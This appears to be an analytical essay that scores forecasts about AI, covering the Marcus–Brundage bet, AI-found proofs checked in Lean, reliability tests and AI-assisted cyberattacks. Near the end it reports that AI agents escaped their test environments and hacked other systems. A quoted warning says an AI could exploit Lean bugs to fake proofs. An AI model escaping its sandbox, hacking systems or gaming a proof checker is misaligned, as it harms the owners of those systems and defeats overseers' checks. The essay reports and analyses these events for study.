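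Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks. An AI that did the first six would still have to do two of the last four. Even if one of those was the proofs task, the other would require a book, a screenplay or a discovery good enough for a major prize. Marcus could therefore win even if an AI matched most people at most tasks. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but seven wouldn't be strong evidence against it.

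If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000, so the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Public forecasts on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance of winning at 17 percent. The money is a weaker incentive than it looks, because both promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, and the result decides only which charities receive them.

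The task about proofs needed clarification. A published proof often relies on dozens of earlier papers that nobody has formalised, and a computer can't check the proof without them. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected, he and Davis, who had framed the task, agreed on an easier version. The judges will choose 20 papers from different areas that rely mainly on results already in formal libraries, and the AI has to convert all 20.

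AI now looks likely to pass that test. According to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic has produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This is one famous proof rather than 20 arbitrary ones, but it is much longer and harder than most. Of the tasks on the 2022 list, this is the one where Marcus's forecast for 2029 seems most likely to fail, though he would lose the bet only if AI also did two others.

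### Mathematics in 2026

In July 2025, Davis and Marcus called Schmidt's forecast of world-class AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy". In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open for about 80 years.

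Even so, Schneier (2026) argued in August, in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". On that view, Schmidt's forecast had not come true by its deadline. But the models were producing new results that professional mathematicians wanted, which would have badly surprised anyone who had planned as if this were a fantasy.

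On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had sorted them into 372 groups of results and tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and warned that manuscripts without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

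If each group stands for one problem, the model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems it tried. That rate is low, but these were open problems, and a method that makes progress on one in eleven of them with a few hours of computation can be applied to thousands more.

Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in ln(x) is prime, or about one in 14 near a million. Adding up these chances for the numbers below n gives an estimate of how many of them are prime. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,630 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is about 130, well under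 √n, which is 1,000.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Their checks covered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier: whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

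*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, written independently by other programmers, went through nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas and found no errors.

### How much did the human do?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the announcement, but argued that many people had misread it. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have found the proof without the brilliant mathematician who guided it for months. The proof also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over many years. Few other fields have anything similar, so he doubted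 the achievement would generalise. It reminded him of 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov and little else followed.

Alpöge's own statement supports the point about guidance. He writes that he had the two of them trying to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and that he steered them to the right setting for it. His timeline starts on 6 October, and he finished in mid-November. An earlier attempt also suggests that guidance mattered. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member simply challenged Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. That attempt failed, although it improved a known result on a related question. Anthropic may have improved the model between August and October, so the comparison isn't a clean test of what Alpöge contributed.

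In the same statement, Alpöge also writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he has little mastery of one of the areas of mathematics the proof relies on. He published a complete argument before he fully understood it. He guided the work by choosing a promising direction, but he didn't do most of it, because Claude solved problems that he couldn't solve himself.

OpenAI's October results are the better test of whether models need an expert to guide them. If almost all of them came from a single prompt, no expert guided the model through those proofs, although people had chosen the problems. The results were less famous than the Riemann hypothesis, so Marcus may still be right about that proof, but his argument doesn't extend to open problems in general.

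OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is a harder case for Marcus. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 agents solved one of the best-known problems about these equations in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, human insight again preceded the AI's work.

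The dispute also matters for the bet with Brundage, which requires a discovery of Nobel calibre "with little or no human involvement". The Riemann proof is important enough, but Alpöge was heavily involved. Most of the October results needed hardly any human involvement, but few people would compare them to Nobel-winning work. The judges would have to settle who had the idea for the Navier–Stokes result before they could accept it.

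Marcus's complaint that the proof was inelegant was soon out of date. He had noted that it would run to 250,000 pages if written out. Three days later, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Marcus also said he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, but that was before anyone could have studied it properly. Alpöge described one of its ideas as "new and shocking".

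### Does Lean vindicate neurosymbolic AI?

In December 2022, Marcus predicted that the field would integrate language models with other techniques, including explicit tools for reasoning. He can fairly say that this is coming true, because Lean is a symbolic tool and Claude working with Lean therefore counts as a neurosymbolic system.

But he also gave a reason, which was that he thought a model built like GPT-3 would be unable to understand things "at an abstract level", so something else would have to supply the abstraction. In Alpöge's account, Claude supplied a great deal of it. Lean can fill in routine steps, but it can't select which lemmas are worth proving or find an idea from one area that might work in another. It would check a human mathematician's proof in the same way, and nobody would conclude that it had done the mathematician's thinking.

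Giving one model the same open problems with and without Lean would be the best way to measure how much a checker helps discovery. OpenAI's release is a rough substitute. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45 percent of the papers came with code that a computer can check. The model wrote the others as ordinary mathematics, and most of those have not turned out to be wrong so far. This suggests that models can find proofs without having a checker approve the final text. It doesn't show that they could have learned to do so without checkers, since OpenAI may have used Lean in training and has not released the model.

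The checker's value is much clearer for establishing trust. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet been retracted, while several without one had. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. He also warned that Lean has had bugs that let people "prove" 0 equals 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs until programmers fix them.

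This record fits LLM-Modulo, in which the checker provides the guarantee, better than the claim that neural networks can't reason. Kambhampati's group did not put a date on the idea, so it gets no score under the rule, but it has held up better than most of the forecasts in the table.

The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use to write software and answer questions. The checking may not transfer to other fields, because no program can verify a business plan or a medical diagnosis the way Lean verifies a proof. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and evidence from office work supports that prediction.

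### Reliability in late 2026

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. Its report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them reached the level Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that level, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two had roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

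A checker like Lean can't catch the weaknesses the models showed. In research, they recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, much as GPT-4 often approved its own bad plans. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

Epoch's staff chose the tasks and graded the answers by hand, and another employer might have set a lower standard. But unlike most benchmark designers, they knew what good work on these tasks looks like. The result supports Marcus's forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026, since a system that matched people across all relevant tasks would have met the standard on at least some of these. It doesn't support the older view that language models only produce plausible nonsense. A model that reaches 82 percent of a professional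 standard is useful if the user can find and fix the rest, and risky otherwise.

### Forecasts of misuse

Marcus predicted in December 2022 that people would start to die in connection with chatbots, and he considered this confirmed in 2023. He also warned of a flood of AI-generated misinformation. In a review two years later, he judged that the misinformation had spread as he expected, but that its effects had been "less than I feared".

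He held his forecast of a large cyberattack with low confidence, and its wording, "may well", is too vague to score. The same problem affects the warning about biological weapons that Dario Amodei, on the other side of the debate, gave the Senate in July 2023. The two to three years he mentioned have passed, but the risk may have been real even if nobody used AI to make such a weapon. Scoring statements like these would require a stated probability and many similar cases.

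The predicted cyberattacks did happen. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) wrote in late October of a deluge of hacks that some people were calling "Black October". He quoted Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who said that things would get "a lot worse before they get better" and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, or fewer than seven a day.

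It is harder to tell how many of these incidents AI caused. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve it, but breach reports don't usually identify the attacker's tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, described another weekly rise in cyber incidents in November, and noted that the affected organisations mostly denied having been attacked, instead blaming systems that AI had overloaded or crashes after hurried security updates.

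The British agency also said that the attacks used no new methods. AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This matches the argument that misuse doesn't require a machine that plans well by itself. In 2023, Chris Anley told the House of Lords that his security firm saw little or no direct evidence of AI in cyberattacks. He was describing that year, and his remark would have been wrong as a forecast within about three years.

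### Agents outside their test environments

Few predictions about loss of control can be scored under this rule, because most people who expected it, including Omohundro, gave no date. Wooldridge told an interviewer in 2023 that nobody need worry about ChatGPT "crawling out of the computer and taking over", but he was talking about ChatGPT as it was that year.

By late 2026, something closer to the first half of that phrase had happened. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

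The disclosures are strong evidence that language models can act beyond the task in front of them, but weaker evidence for Omohundro's account, in which an agent has a lasting goal and seeks resources because they help with it. An agent could also break out to finish an assigned task quickly, and it would do the same damage to the system it hacked. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the agent did after it broke out and whether it tried to stay out.

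The forecasts of safety have held so far, but the periods they cover haven't ended. The House of Lords committee's three years end in February 2027, and Marcus said nobody need worry about extinction by 2030. Even if these forecasts come true, that will be weak evidence that the risk was low. Nobody would be left to record a failed forecast of human survival. And if the risk of an existential catastrophe were 1 percent a year, a rate that would alarm almost everyone, a forecast of three safe years would still come true 97 percent of the time.
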